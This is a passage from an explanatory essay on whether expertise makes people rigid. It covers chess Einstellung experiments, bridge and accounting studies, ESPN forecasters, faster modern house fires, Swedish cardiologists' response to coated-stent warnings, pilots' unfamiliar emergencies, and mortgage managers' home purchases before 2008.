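Klein and Kahneman had different experts in mind. Klein thought the experts he had studied were less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because their mistakes could put them in danger. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions outside their field. A structural engineer knows when a problem needs a chemical engineer, or another structural engineer who has worked with different materials. In Klein's view, people whose work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes learn the limits of their skill.

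Kahneman was more concerned with people like the financial advisers, who have no skill at part of their job and don't know it. An intuition that comes from a crude shortcut feels the same as one that comes from years of good practice. Encouraging feedback on short-term judgments can add to the false confidence, because people may then feel just as sure of their long-term judgments, which they can rarely check.

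These views are compatible. Kahneman and Klein repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, but add that non-experts certainly do not. The saying is therefore little help to people trying to find out whether they are experts, since both groups may feel equally sure. Klein's engineers can tell that a problem is outside their field from what they have studied and worked on, so they don't have to rely on a feeling.

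The two men agreed that experts can often notice something odd in a situation, but are bad at judging where their own hunches come from. A fire commander who expects smoke to turn white can see that it hasn't. But the commander has no comparable way to check whether a hunch comes from hundreds of similar fires or from a superficial resemblance to one.

People can be wrong about the source of a judgment they made only a minute ago. If researchers ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 and then ask them to estimate the average price, the first question makes them think of cars like Mercedes and BMWs. If the first question mentions $30,000 instead, they are more likely to think of a Volkswagen. Kahneman and Klein say estimates from the two versions can differ by as much as $35,000. Yet people in such experiments confidently deny that the first number influenced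 them.

Kahneman and Klein did not test experts on both abilities. Their evidence that experts can notice oddities comes mainly from books by doctors about colleagues who sensed that a patient's illness fitted no familiar pattern, and they credit only "some physicians" with this ability. The headache study also suggests that doctors have at least a weak sense of when their judgments are right. But a physician who felt 84% sure of a wrong decision and 89% sure of a right one would find it hard to use that difference to decide which patients to examine again.

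## Does expertise make people less flexible?

Experts who are unsure of their first idea can look for a better one, but a familiar solution that has already come to mind may keep them from finding it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Because experts have more familiar solutions than other people do, some psychologists have concluded that expertise makes people rigid. Others expect experts to be more flexible, because they know more methods and notice finer differences between situations.

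### Luchins's water jugs

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water using three jugs of different sizes. They could fill and empty the jugs as often as they liked, but they had to fill them to the top. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe a problem with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, where the goal is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, use it to fill the 21-unit jug once, and then use it to fill the smallest jug twice:

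127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After solving five problems with this method, the volunteers were given two that also had a much shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20, the old method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But it is easier to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off three units. More than 80% of the volunteers kept using the long method.

The last problem looked like the others, but the long method no longer worked. For example, if the jugs hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the goal is 25, the long method gives 42, while filling the 28-unit jug and pouring off 3 units gives 25. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that 64% of the volunteers failed to solve the last problem, compared with only 5% of a group that had skipped the five practice problems.

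After a few minutes of practice, most people could no longer find a solution that took a single subtraction. But they had only just learned one method, whereas experts have spent years learning many.

### A familiar checkmate

In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players practice with a well-known checkmate, then showed them a position that allowed both that checkmate and two shorter ones. Ten players missed both shorter ones. The other two, a master and a grandmaster, found at least one. But most of the players were not especially strong, and Saariluoma had asked them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, so they had little reason to keep looking after they found one.

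Bilalić and colleagues used the same checkmate, smothered mate, but left out the practice because every good player already knows the pattern. The attacker gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then checkmates with a knight. In the position they chose, this took five moves, and a less familiar checkmate took only three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Another 24 players, all weaker, saw only the second position.

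| Players | Number | Average rating | Found the quicker mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 2443 | 50% | All who had missed it |
| Masters | 11 | 2305 | 18% | All who had missed it |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 2129 | 0% | All who had missed it |
| Class A | 8 | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
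| Class B | 8 | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

Every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All 23 players who had missed the quicker mate found it once the bishop had moved, so it was within their ability. The researchers also tried the original position on some players below candidate master level, who all missed the quicker mate too. So the experts did worse than they could have, but no worse than less skilled players.

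To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues compared strong players who were given the distraction with weaker players who weren't. Distracted international masters did about as well as Class A players, masters about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters no better than average players. These gaps are roughly 600 rating points, or three standard deviations, and the weaker player would almost never win a game. However, the groups were small, and the candidate masters scored zero, the lowest possible score, so their full decline couldn't be measured.

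A second experiment supports the estimate better. In it, 36 other experts looked for the best move in five positions, each of which also had a more familiar move that was good but not the best. In the four harder positions, the grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, the masters 69% and the candidate masters 35%. When the researchers removed the familiar move, the weaker players from the first experiment scored 91%, 66% and 47%. In the fifth position, where the best move was easier to find, every expert found it, but fewer than half of the average players did. Whether a familiar idea keeps someone from finding a better one therefore depends on how hard the better one is for that person to see.

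Other experts underestimated the effect. The researchers showed 12 of them, with an average rating of 2231, both solutions to the smothered mate problem and asked how many players would find the quicker one. Their average guess for international masters was 86%, but the real figure was 50%. For masters they guessed 74%, when only 18% had succeeded, and for candidate masters 59%, when none had found it. One said that no master would miss it. The experts had just seen the answer, which probably made it look easy to find. People who review a colleague's mistake also know the answer already.

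All six grandmasters found the quicker mate, but this may overstate how reliably grandmasters do so. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all the experts and estimated that an average grandmaster had only a 64% chance of finding it.

The other players may also have failed partly because they stopped searching too soon after finding a satisfactory answer, though it is unclear how much this contributed. Like the players who succeeded, they typically spent seven to ten seconds looking for an alternative, but some of them needed much longer. When the smothered mate was impossible, the masters took 44 seconds on average to find the quicker mate, and the candidate masters took two minutes.

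### Where the players looked

Eye movements suggest that stopping the search early does not fully explain why players miss the quicker mate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in an earlier paper also called *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where candidate masters looked while studying the smothered mate position. Again, none of them found the quicker mate. They said they were searching for a shorter solution, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those that mattered for the quicker one.

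Bilalić and McLeod report that there were five of these players, who searched for an average of 37 seconds before declaring the smothered mate the quickest. This should have been long enough to find the quicker mate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) say that players of similar strength who saw only the altered position found it in 37 seconds. Players who had seen the original position first took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, although they already knew where nearly all the pieces stood. When the researchers told the five players that the same quick mate had been possible before, one insisted that the earlier problem must have been different.

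According to the researchers, a familiar pattern guides attention. Once players recognise the smothered mate, the squares involved seem important, so they look at them again. What they see there fits the smothered mate, which makes the idea seem even better. Eye movements alone can't prove this, since the players may have looked at those squares only because they couldn't stop thinking about the smothered mate. Either way, they believed they were searching the whole board when they were not.

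Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they called novices. In one problem, a move in the corner of the board looked like the start of a familiar checkmate. The checkmate didn't work, but the move was still good. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, and they kept looking at that corner until they answered. Two of these experts and four of these novices had not ruled out the checkmate, so they had misread the position rather than settled for a move that was good enough.

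The other nine experts chose one of the best moves, which were elsewhere on the board. They gradually spent less time looking at the corner but glanced back at it more often, apparently to see how their new move would affect the pieces there. So looking at a familiar feature doesn't always mean that someone is stuck.

In three further problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players notice the familiar idea has failed when the move is bad, but have no reason to keep looking when it is good. This helps only players who can see that the move is bad. In one of the positions used by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet fewer candidate masters found the best move there than in any of the study's other positions.

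Bilalić and McLeod think the same process explains many other errors, such as when doctors accept a colleague's diagnosis too readily or radiologists find one abnormality on an X-ray and miss a second. The chess studies don't establish this. In their 2010 paper, Bilalić and colleagues only hoped that later research would show whether the mechanism was the same, and Sheridan and Reingold note that the cause of the radiologists' misses is disputed.

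### When the rules change

In these chess problems, the rules stayed the same and the players already knew enough to find the better move. In a changed environment, the old method may stop working altogether. Several researchers have simulated such a change by altering a task that experts knew well.

Their results are easy to misread because a larger drop in score doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. Suppose experts score 80 at a game and novices score 50. After a change in the rules, the experts score 60 and the novices 45. The experts dropped 20 points and the novices only five, but the experts still play better. They may have dropped further partly because they started with higher scores.

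In the best-known study of this kind, from 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Changes to how the game looked disrupted novices more than experts, but changes to its deeper structure disrupted experts more. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the change that troubled the experts as one to the bidding, the stage when players compete to set the terms of the hand. The usual explanation is that the experts had practised the old procedures until they became automatic, and so had trouble replacing them. Their performance dropped more than the novices' did, but Bilalić and colleagues point out that they still played the modified game better.

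In another study, the experts seemed to lose most of their advantage. Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989), in *Performance ≠ Behavior*, compared three factory schedulers with six to 20 years of experience to six students with less than an hour of training. Both groups rearranged magnetic cards on a board to deal with problems such as a machine shutdown or a late delivery. The task came from the schedulers' own factory, but the researchers had simplified it and ruled out some of the usual options.

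The first problem suited a routine the schedulers already used. All three applied it immediately and finished in about a minute, while the students took more than three and a half minutes on average. On a harder problem, the schedulers took 15.5 minutes and the students took 17.2. The schedulers began with the same sensible strategy, but then kept proposing changes that were possible at the factory but not in the experiment. The most experienced scheduler had the most trouble with this.

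Huguenard and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the expert schedulers' schedules and the students', but with only three experts they could have detected only a very large difference. On the harder problem, two of the three schedulers produced a workable schedule, compared with two of the six students. So the study gives no good evidence that the schedulers did worse than the students, although the schedulers did repeatedly try things that the new rules forbade.

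In 1991 Garry Marchant and three colleagues had people read about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions, then tested whether they could apply it. According to Wiley, the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly, even though they had just read it. A plausible explanation is that the experts had deducted this type of expense many times and still saw it as deductible, while the novices had no such habit to overcome. The result concerns an exception to a familiar rule, and doesn't mean that a novice would prepare a better tax return overall.

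Knowledge can also make experts worse at tasks outside their field. Wiley gave people three words and asked for a fourth that went with all of them. For example, "plate", "broken" and "shot" all go with "glass", but a baseball fan may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on items like this one, where their knowledge suggested a wrong answer. Wiley chose these items to mislead them, so the experiment shows that knowledge can interfere with a search for ideas, but not how often it does so in ordinary life.

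The evidence for another often-quoted example is much weaker. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. Two years later, a better-controlled study by Ross Vasta and colleagues found instead that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

### Basketball forecasts and jars of marbles

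Experts may also fail to use a skill they already have because they don't recognise that a new problem calls for it. This is a different failure from old habits blocking a better method.

In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) studied writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN who had predicted professional basketball playoff series. The first team to win four games wins a series. For each series, the experts gave one team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games. An ESPN editor also asked the later experts for that team's chance of winning the series.

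An expert's forecast for a series should follow from their forecasts for its games. Suppose an expert gives a team a 65% chance in each of its four home games and a 45% chance in each of its three away games. If the result of one game doesn't affect the next, the team has a 64.1% chance of winning the series, so an expert who says 60% is off by 4.1 percentage points. This measures whether the forecasts agree with each other, not whether they predicted the winner. On average, the experts were off by 6.8 points and readers of an ESPN basketball blog by 12.9.

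Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same editor asked the experts to solve problems about seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles. The experts had to imagine drawing one marble from each jar and estimate the chance that at least four would be black. For each expert, the researchers set the number of black marbles in each jar to match the percentage that expert had once given for the corresponding game of a seven-game series. A 65% chance of winning the first game became 65 black marbles in the first jar. The problems therefore required the same arithmetic as working out the chance of winning the series, but they didn't mention teams or games.

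On the marble questions, the 44 experts were off by 13.5 points on average, compared with 6.6 on the matching basketball forecasts. Only 28% of their marble answers were within five points of the correct one, compared with 54% of their basketball answers. They would have done better by repeating the percentage of black marbles in the first jar. Experts who had been consistent about basketball were hardly more likely than the rest to do well with marbles.

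Green and colleagues conclude that the experts had learned rules of thumb for basketball rather than the general logic of a seven-game series. For example, when every jar held 95 black marbles, most of the experts put the chance of drawing at least four black marbles in seven draws at 95%. The correct answer is more than 99.98%, because at least four of the seven marbles would have to not be black for the attempt to fail. The experts improved over the first four problems, even without feedback, so lack of interest alone does not explain their poor start.

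The two tasks differed in more than the missing teams and games. In the basketball task the experts had chosen the seven percentages themselves, which may have made it easier to give a consistent final answer. They may also have believed that the result of one game affects the next, whereas the marble draws were independent. Green and colleagues doubt that such beliefs were strong, because nearly 80% of the experts' series forecasts were within ten points of what independent games would imply. More importantly, only experts took part in the main marbles experiment. Its results show that they did much worse than they had earlier, but not that novices would have done better.

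Experts can also look unskilled in a laboratory because their habits suit conditions that the laboratory leaves out. Green and colleagues describe a study in which construction executives bid as badly as undergraduates in an artificial auction. When several firms compete for a contract whose cost is uncertain, the winner is often the one that has underestimated the cost most. The executives didn't allow enough for this. Later interviews suggested that they had less reason to worry about it at work, where a firm could amend or cancel a bid that turned out to be too low.

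### Less expertise or more?

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management scholar Erik Dane (2010) proposes a theory of when experts become rigid. He defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in the knowledge structures experts use to understand their field. Experts tend to become more entrenched as they gain expertise, but Dane thinks they can avoid this if their tasks vary and they pay attention to things outside the field. In his theory, an accountant who handles many kinds of business and has serious interests elsewhere should adapt more easily than one who has prepared the same type of return for 20 years.

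This argument is theoretical, and the chess experiments do not test it. A chess rating measures a player's strength, not how varied their practice has been or what they do away from the board. Strong players may have seen a greater variety of positions, but they have also seen more positions of every kind.

Bilalić and colleagues doubt that expertise itself makes people rigid. They argue that bridge with new rules is a different game, so the bridge players were no longer experts at it. Even so, they still beat the novices. The same objection applies to baseball fans solving word puzzles. In chess, where the players were tested in their own field, the strongest were the least likely to fall into the trap. The researchers conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more."

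That is a fair reading of the chess results, but it is not practical advice for most people, because none of the candidate masters found the quicker mate even though they were already three standard deviations above the average player. The argument about bridge also excludes the cases most relevant to a changed environment. If every change of rules creates a new field, no experiment could show that experts adapt badly to new rules. The accountants were still in the same profession when one familiar rule stopped applying, and they were less likely than novices to act on the new one.

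A third chess experiment comes closer to such a change. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as all the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again, so the bishop's position was no longer a reason to reject the plan, as it normally would be.

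Four of the five grandmasters chose the right plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players considered it and dismissed it. The successful ones were dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they re-examined the plan and saw why the knight's new position mattered. Their greater knowledge of chess helped because the rules that made the knight important had not changed, whereas the accountants' greater experience was with a rule that no longer applied.

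## What have working experts done when their environment changed?

Researchers told the bridge players and accountants in the laboratory studies that a rule had changed. At work, a change may happen over decades without any announcement. Firefighters have faced this kind of change, because a fire grows far faster in a modern living room than in one with 1950s furniture.

### Faster house fires

Manufacturers have replaced the cotton padding in sofas and chairs with polyurethane foam. *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (Kerber, 2012) describes a study from the early 1980s that compared burning chairs. A cotton chair's heat output peaked at 370 kilowatts after about 15 minutes. A foam chair with a synthetic cover peaked at 1,990 kilowatts after a little over four minutes. The two chairs gave off almost the same total heat, but the foam chair released it much faster.

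Kerber, who worked for the safety-testing company UL, then burned three pairs of whole living rooms. One room in each pair had modern furnishings and the other had older-style ones, many from second-hand shops. Kerber lit each fire with a candle on the sofa and timed how long the room took to reach flashover, the sudden ignition of a whole room.

| Pair | Modern room | Older-style room |
|---|---|---|
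| First | 3 min 40 s | 29 min 30 s |
| Second | 4 min 45 s | 34 min 15 s |
| Third (larger rooms) | 3 min 20 s | No flashover in 30 minutes |

The second pair is the most informative because its rooms differed only in the sofa and chair. The older-style room held more fuel by weight but took seven times as long to reach flashover. Kerber burned each room only once, so the exact times could easily vary, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of at least 25 minutes in every pair.

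A crew arriving ten minutes after each fire started would have found the fire in the older-style rooms still mostly on the sofa. All three modern rooms would have reached flashover at least five minutes before the crew arrived.

Houses have changed as well. The average new American house grew from about 144 square metres in 1973 to more than 232 in 2008, and newer houses tend to have higher ceilings and fewer internal walls. A larger space holds more air to feed a fire. In an open floor plan, crews also can't confine a fire by closing a door, which is one of their simplest tactics.

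Opening a door has become more dangerous too. Firefighters open doors and windows to get in and to let out heat and smoke. But modern furniture burns so fast that, in a closed and well-sealed house, the fire can use up much of the oxygen before a crew arrives. The fire is then ventilation-limited: it gives off less heat, although plenty of fuel remains, and only the lack of air is holding it back. If a firefighter opens the front door or a window breaks, fresh air reaches the fire, which grows again and may bring the room to flashover. UL found that crews used to have about eight minutes to recover from a badly timed opening and now have about two. The paired burns don't show this effect, because each room had an opening at least 2.4 metres wide in its front wall, which gave the fire plenty of air from the start.

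These changes affect some of the main things a commander learns from experience, such as how long a fire will stay in one room and what happens when the crew opens a door. A fire is still predictable from what is burning and how much air it has. But a commander who learned from fires in cotton sofas may expect to have more time than the crew gets when a foam sofa burns.

It is much harder to tell whether commanders actually made this mistake, because Kerber measured fires and not anyone's judgment, and the evidence about crews is indirect. Over about 30 years, American firefighters' rate of death from traumatic injuries outside buildings fell, while deaths inside buildings kept rising. Firefighters spent, on average, less than 1% of their training on how fires behave. We would expect this if crews were applying old timings to new fires. But Kerber also found that newer windows, interior doors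 and wall linings fail sooner, which could put crews in more danger even if their commander reads the fire well.

A direct test would compare what crews did at similar fires over the years, such as how long they took to get water on the fire after opening a door. It would also compare veterans with newer officers. Both groups face modern fires, but only the veterans learned on the older kind, so a difference between them could show whether that earlier experience interfered with their decisions.

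### Cardiologists and the coated stents

Swedish cardiologists had a much clearer signal that something was wrong. They often treat a narrowed heart artery by inserting a stent, a small metal tube that holds it open. The artery may later narrow again, so manufacturers developed stents with a drug coating to prevent this, which reached Europe in 2002. Early trials found much less renarrowing and no increase in deaths or heart attacks, and by 2006 about 60% of the stents Swedish cardiologists used were coated.

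That year, researchers told a European cardiology congress that patients with coated stents had died or had serious heart attacks more often than those with bare metal ones. The suspected cause was blood clots, because the drug in the coating can interfere with the body's protection against them. A Swedish study also found more deaths up to three years after treatment, and in December 2006 the Swedish authorities asked doctors to restrict the use of coated stents.

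Most cardiologists quickly cut back on coated stents. Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2024), in *Do responses to news matter?*, followed 121 cardiologists and nearly 52,000 patients through a national register of stent procedures. Within a year, the coated stents' share had fallen below 10%. An earlier version, *Information Shocks and Provider Responsiveness* (Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues, 2019), gives a smaller drop, from about 65% to under 20%. On either figure, the cardiologists largely abandoned their preferred device in about a year. The total number of stents hardly changed, so they must have gone back to bare ones.

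The change was unusually easy to make. Cardiologists insert both kinds of stent in the same way, and many had used bare-metal ones for years. They were on salaries, so their choice of stent didn't affect their income. They also learned from the warnings what the problem was and what to use instead.

The cardiologists could hardly have found the problem on their own. A typical cardiologist in the study inserted about five stents a month, and fewer than one patient in 100 developed a clot in the stent within a year. At that rate, a cardiologist would see such a clot about once every two years, far too rarely to tell whether one kind of stent causes more of them. Because doctors in 2006 were responding to new information about the same stents, the Swedish figures show how experts respond to a public warning, but not whether they notice a danger from their own cases.

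Doctors often respond less strongly than this. A review of 20 years of drug-risk warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration, cited by Avdic and colleagues, found that many had a delayed effect or none. In another case, researchers showed that two drugs did not work in combination. Doctors then prescribed the combination less on average, but many prescribed it more.

### Did the fastest cardiologists do best?

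Some Swedish cardiologists reacted to the warnings much more slowly than others. In 2019, Avdic and colleagues sorted 105 cardiologists by whether they had been faster or slower than the median to adopt coated stents, and then to give them up. Patients usually got whichever cardiologist was on duty, so sicker patients are unlikely to have chosen particular doctors. For each of the other groups, the table shows how many more patients per 100 had a complication within three years than among patients of cardiologists who were slow both times. Complications included death, a heart attack, a clot, renarrowing and a repeat procedure, and about 25 patients in 100 had at least one.

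| Adopted coated stents | Gave them up | Cardiologists | Extra complications per 100 patients, 2002–2011 | Extra complications per 100 patients treated during the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Slowly | 39 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Slowly | Quickly | 14 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Quickly | Slowly | 13 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Quickly | Quickly | 39 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

During the warnings, patients did worse if their cardiologists gave up coated stents quickly, whether those cardiologists had been quick or slow to adopt them. Much of the difference came from repeat procedures, as expected, since coated stents are meant to keep arteries from renarrowing. But patients of cardiologists who were quick both to adopt and to give up the stents also had 2.4 more heart attacks and 1.1 more deaths per 100. Patients of those who were slow to adopt and quick to give up showed no reliable increase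 in either, so it is hard to attribute the extra heart attacks and deaths to the return to bare stents.

The 2024 paper dropped these four groups. It defined slow cardiologists only by how they responded to the early good news, and compared the slowest quarter with everyone else. Patients of the slowest quarter were 13% less likely to have a heart attack within a year. About 56 in every 1,000 patients had one, so this means roughly seven fewer per 1,000. There was no reliable difference in deaths over the whole period. This result favours caution about a new device, but it doesn't mean doctors should be slow to heed a warning.

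Avdic and colleagues think slow adopters were partly better at choosing which patients should get a coated stent. To test this, they used cardiologists' choices after new guidelines came out in late 2007 to estimate how likely each earlier patient would have been to get a coated stent under those guidelines. They counted the gap between this likelihood and the stent the patient actually got as an error. Slow adopters made smaller errors.

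Some of this advantage is automatic, however. Under the guidelines, the average patient had only about a one in three chance of getting a coated stent. For such a patient, a bare stent counts as an error of 0.33 and a coated one as 0.67, so anyone who used fewer coated stents would tend to score better, even without choosing patients more carefully. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the guidelines later advised against coated stents, such as very long blockages. Slow adopters treated fewer patients who had these warning signs, and patients with several of them did worse.

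Even this doesn't explain the whole difference in heart attacks. Slow adopters' patients still had fewer heart attacks after the guidelines made cardiologists' choices more alike, so the slow adopters may simply have been better doctors. About 59% of them, compared with 11% of the rest, worked in teaching hospitals, where they may have heard about studies still under way. Over three quarters of the variation in adoption speed was between hospitals rather than between colleagues in the same one, so what looks like an individual's judgment may depend a good deal on the hospital.

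Later evidence supported only some of the warnings. In September 2007, the Swedish researchers reported that, with another year of follow-up, they no longer found more deaths among patients with coated stents. The new guidelines recommended the stents again for suitable patients, but advised against them in certain complicated cases and for people who bled easily or were unlikely to take blood-thinning drugs. Heart attacks were then less common, and renarrowing more common, than among similar patients in earlier years.

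A cardiologist who stopped using coated stents in 2006 was responding reasonably to the evidence at the time, but partly to a danger that later data did not confirm. The speed at which experts change their behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how well they have adapted.

### Does experience slow doctors down?

In Sweden, cardiologists' experience did not predict how quickly they adopted coated stents. It also did not predict which of the four groups they belonged to, although that comparison covered only 76 cardiologists.

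*Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News* (2018), an American study by Bradley Staats, Diwas KC and Francesca Gino, examined about 147,000 procedures by 399 cardiologists. In 2024, Avdic and colleagues wrote that the study had found that more experienced cardiologists responded more slowly to the bad news about coated stents. The 2019 version of their own paper had said that the study found experienced cardiologists responded faster. The 2024 description is presumably a correction.

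The American study's data also need checking, because other researchers have seriously questioned the data in several of Gino's papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data for each joint study, Staats writes that Gino did not collect, analyse or review the hospital data. Gino was responsible for the paper's two laboratory experiments, and Staats and KC report that they never had the raw data from them. These concerns are therefore not a reason to set aside the hospital result, but the experiments add little support to it.

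The two countries' results don't settle whether experience makes doctors slower to change. The Swedish study mainly tested how experience affected the response to good news, while the American one concerned bad news. American doctors also had financial incentives that salaried Swedish doctors did not.

Cardiologists who move to a new region are a clearer example of experts adapting. Avdic and colleagues describe a 2018 study by David Molitor, which found that these cardiologists largely changed their treatment decisions to match local practice. Established habits evidently don't prevent doctors from changing when everyone nearby already works differently. But doctors who copy their new colleagues haven't necessarily noticed how the patients differ, and local practice may be no better than what they did before.

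### Airline pilots and unfamiliar emergencies

The firefighters and cardiologists faced changes that researchers could not control. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, so researchers can present them with the same emergency in a familiar form and then in an unfamiliar one. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams did this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, in a study published in 2013.

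*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that 18 pilots all responded correctly when emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes how pilots responded to three emergencies: a stall (when the wings lose lift), wind shear near the ground (a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction) and an engine failure on take-off. The researchers' measures included how long pilots took to respond, how much altitude they lost and how often they recovered. When an event surprised them, pilots responded more slowly and carried out the correct procedure less well.

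The pilots probably made these errors because they had trouble recognising which emergency they were in. They had just handled the same emergencies perfectly, so they must have learned the procedures. Casner described typical drills as exercises in which "people know exactly what's coming and when." A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall doesn't have to work out that the plane is stalling. Such training can teach the right action without teaching the cues for when to use it, and in the recognition-primed decision model an expert needs both.

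These pilots had learned in one setting and had to use their skill in another. That is closer to Hogarth's revised idea of a wicked environment than to the change in house fires, because stalls and engine failures had not changed since the pilots trained. Their feedback in training had been fast and accurate, but it came from a narrower range of situations than they might meet in the air.

The unfamiliar emergencies were also surprising, which makes the result harder to interpret. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that surprise, or the startle it can cause, may account for the poorer performance. A pilot might have recognised an unusual stall if calmly warned that something was about to happen. The researchers also chose situations outside the usual training, so the pilots' error rate in the simulator doesn't show how often they would make mistakes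 on real flights. The study had no group of less experienced pilots, so it can't show whether experience helped or hindered performance.

### The managers who bought more houses

Pilots in an unfamiliar emergency at least know that something is wrong, but people in the American mortgage business seem to have missed a much larger change before the financial crisis of 2008. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. During the boom, banks packaged huge numbers of mortgages into investments and sold them, a process called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the managers running this business had known a crash was coming.

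Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what managers did with their own homes to test whether they expected a housing crash. A manager who expected one might still sell risky mortgage investments at work to earn a bonus, but would have good reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one. Personal home transactions are therefore better evidence of what the managers believed than their decisions at work.

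The researchers chose 400 mid-level managers, many of them vice presidents or managing directors, from the attendance list of a large securitisation conference in early 2006. They used public records to trace the managers' property dealings. For comparison, they also traced those of 400 analysts who studied company shares but not housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms, so they also tended to earn more during the boom. The lawyers matched the managers in age and place of work.

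The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each group. The first three rows count homes that people sold without buying a replacement. The last three count second homes and moves to a more expensive home.

| Transaction and year | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
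| Bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not rush to sell before the crash, and they bought more than either comparison group in all three years. Most of the yearly differences are small enough to be chance. The clearest difference was in 2005, when managers made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners than share analysts did, adjusted for age and whether they already owned more than one home. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York, though the Californian comparison included only 52 people. Over the whole decade, the managers did significantly worse on property than either the analysts or the lawyers.

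Rising pay could explain some of the buying. Managers who bought homes in 2000–2003 had an average income of about $246,000, compared with $339,000 for those who bought in 2004–2006. But managers who expected a housing crash should also have expected their bonuses to shrink, and so chosen cheaper homes relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this, though their income data were patchy. Managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell in 2007–2009 the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

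The managers may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders. Cheng and colleagues think this would have been difficult and costly, but they could not see anyone's full finances. They also could not tell what the managers thought about subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), because the managers did not borrow in that market. A manager could have known that many of those loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall in wealthier neighbourhoods.

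The bubble may also have been impossible to identify from the information available at the time. If so, the managers had no valid cue to overlook, and their years in the business had taught them little about when prices would fall. That would explain why they did no better than the analysts and lawyers, but not why they did worse, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that overoptimism played a part.

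In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that one group of outsiders, lawyers who specialised in real estate, did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. Perhaps the lawyers got more useful cues from handling individual property deals than the managers got from pricing thousands of mortgages at once. But the lawyers may also have had less bonus money to spend on second homes, and their better results don't prove that they saw the crash coming.

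## Why is a changed environment hard to notice?

The managers who bought houses in 2005 may have had no sign that a crash was coming. Other changes leave signs, but how soon an expert could notice them depends on whether the change brings new cues, gives familiar cues a new meaning, or affects how often each outcome occurs.

New cues are the easiest to notice because they can look strange immediately. A driver from a small town can see from the rails in the road that a city has trams, before having an accident. But people can miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* reports that this happens to anaesthetists too, perhaps far more often than most people think. In the study, anaesthetists planned care for five simulated patients who were healthy or had only minor problems. The paper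 suggests that assessing one easy patient after another may lower a doctor's attention.

When a familiar cue changes its meaning, as redness did for the fruit buyer, the scene looks the same. Unless someone announces the change, as the Swedish authorities did with coated stents, the first sign is that judgments start turning out badly.

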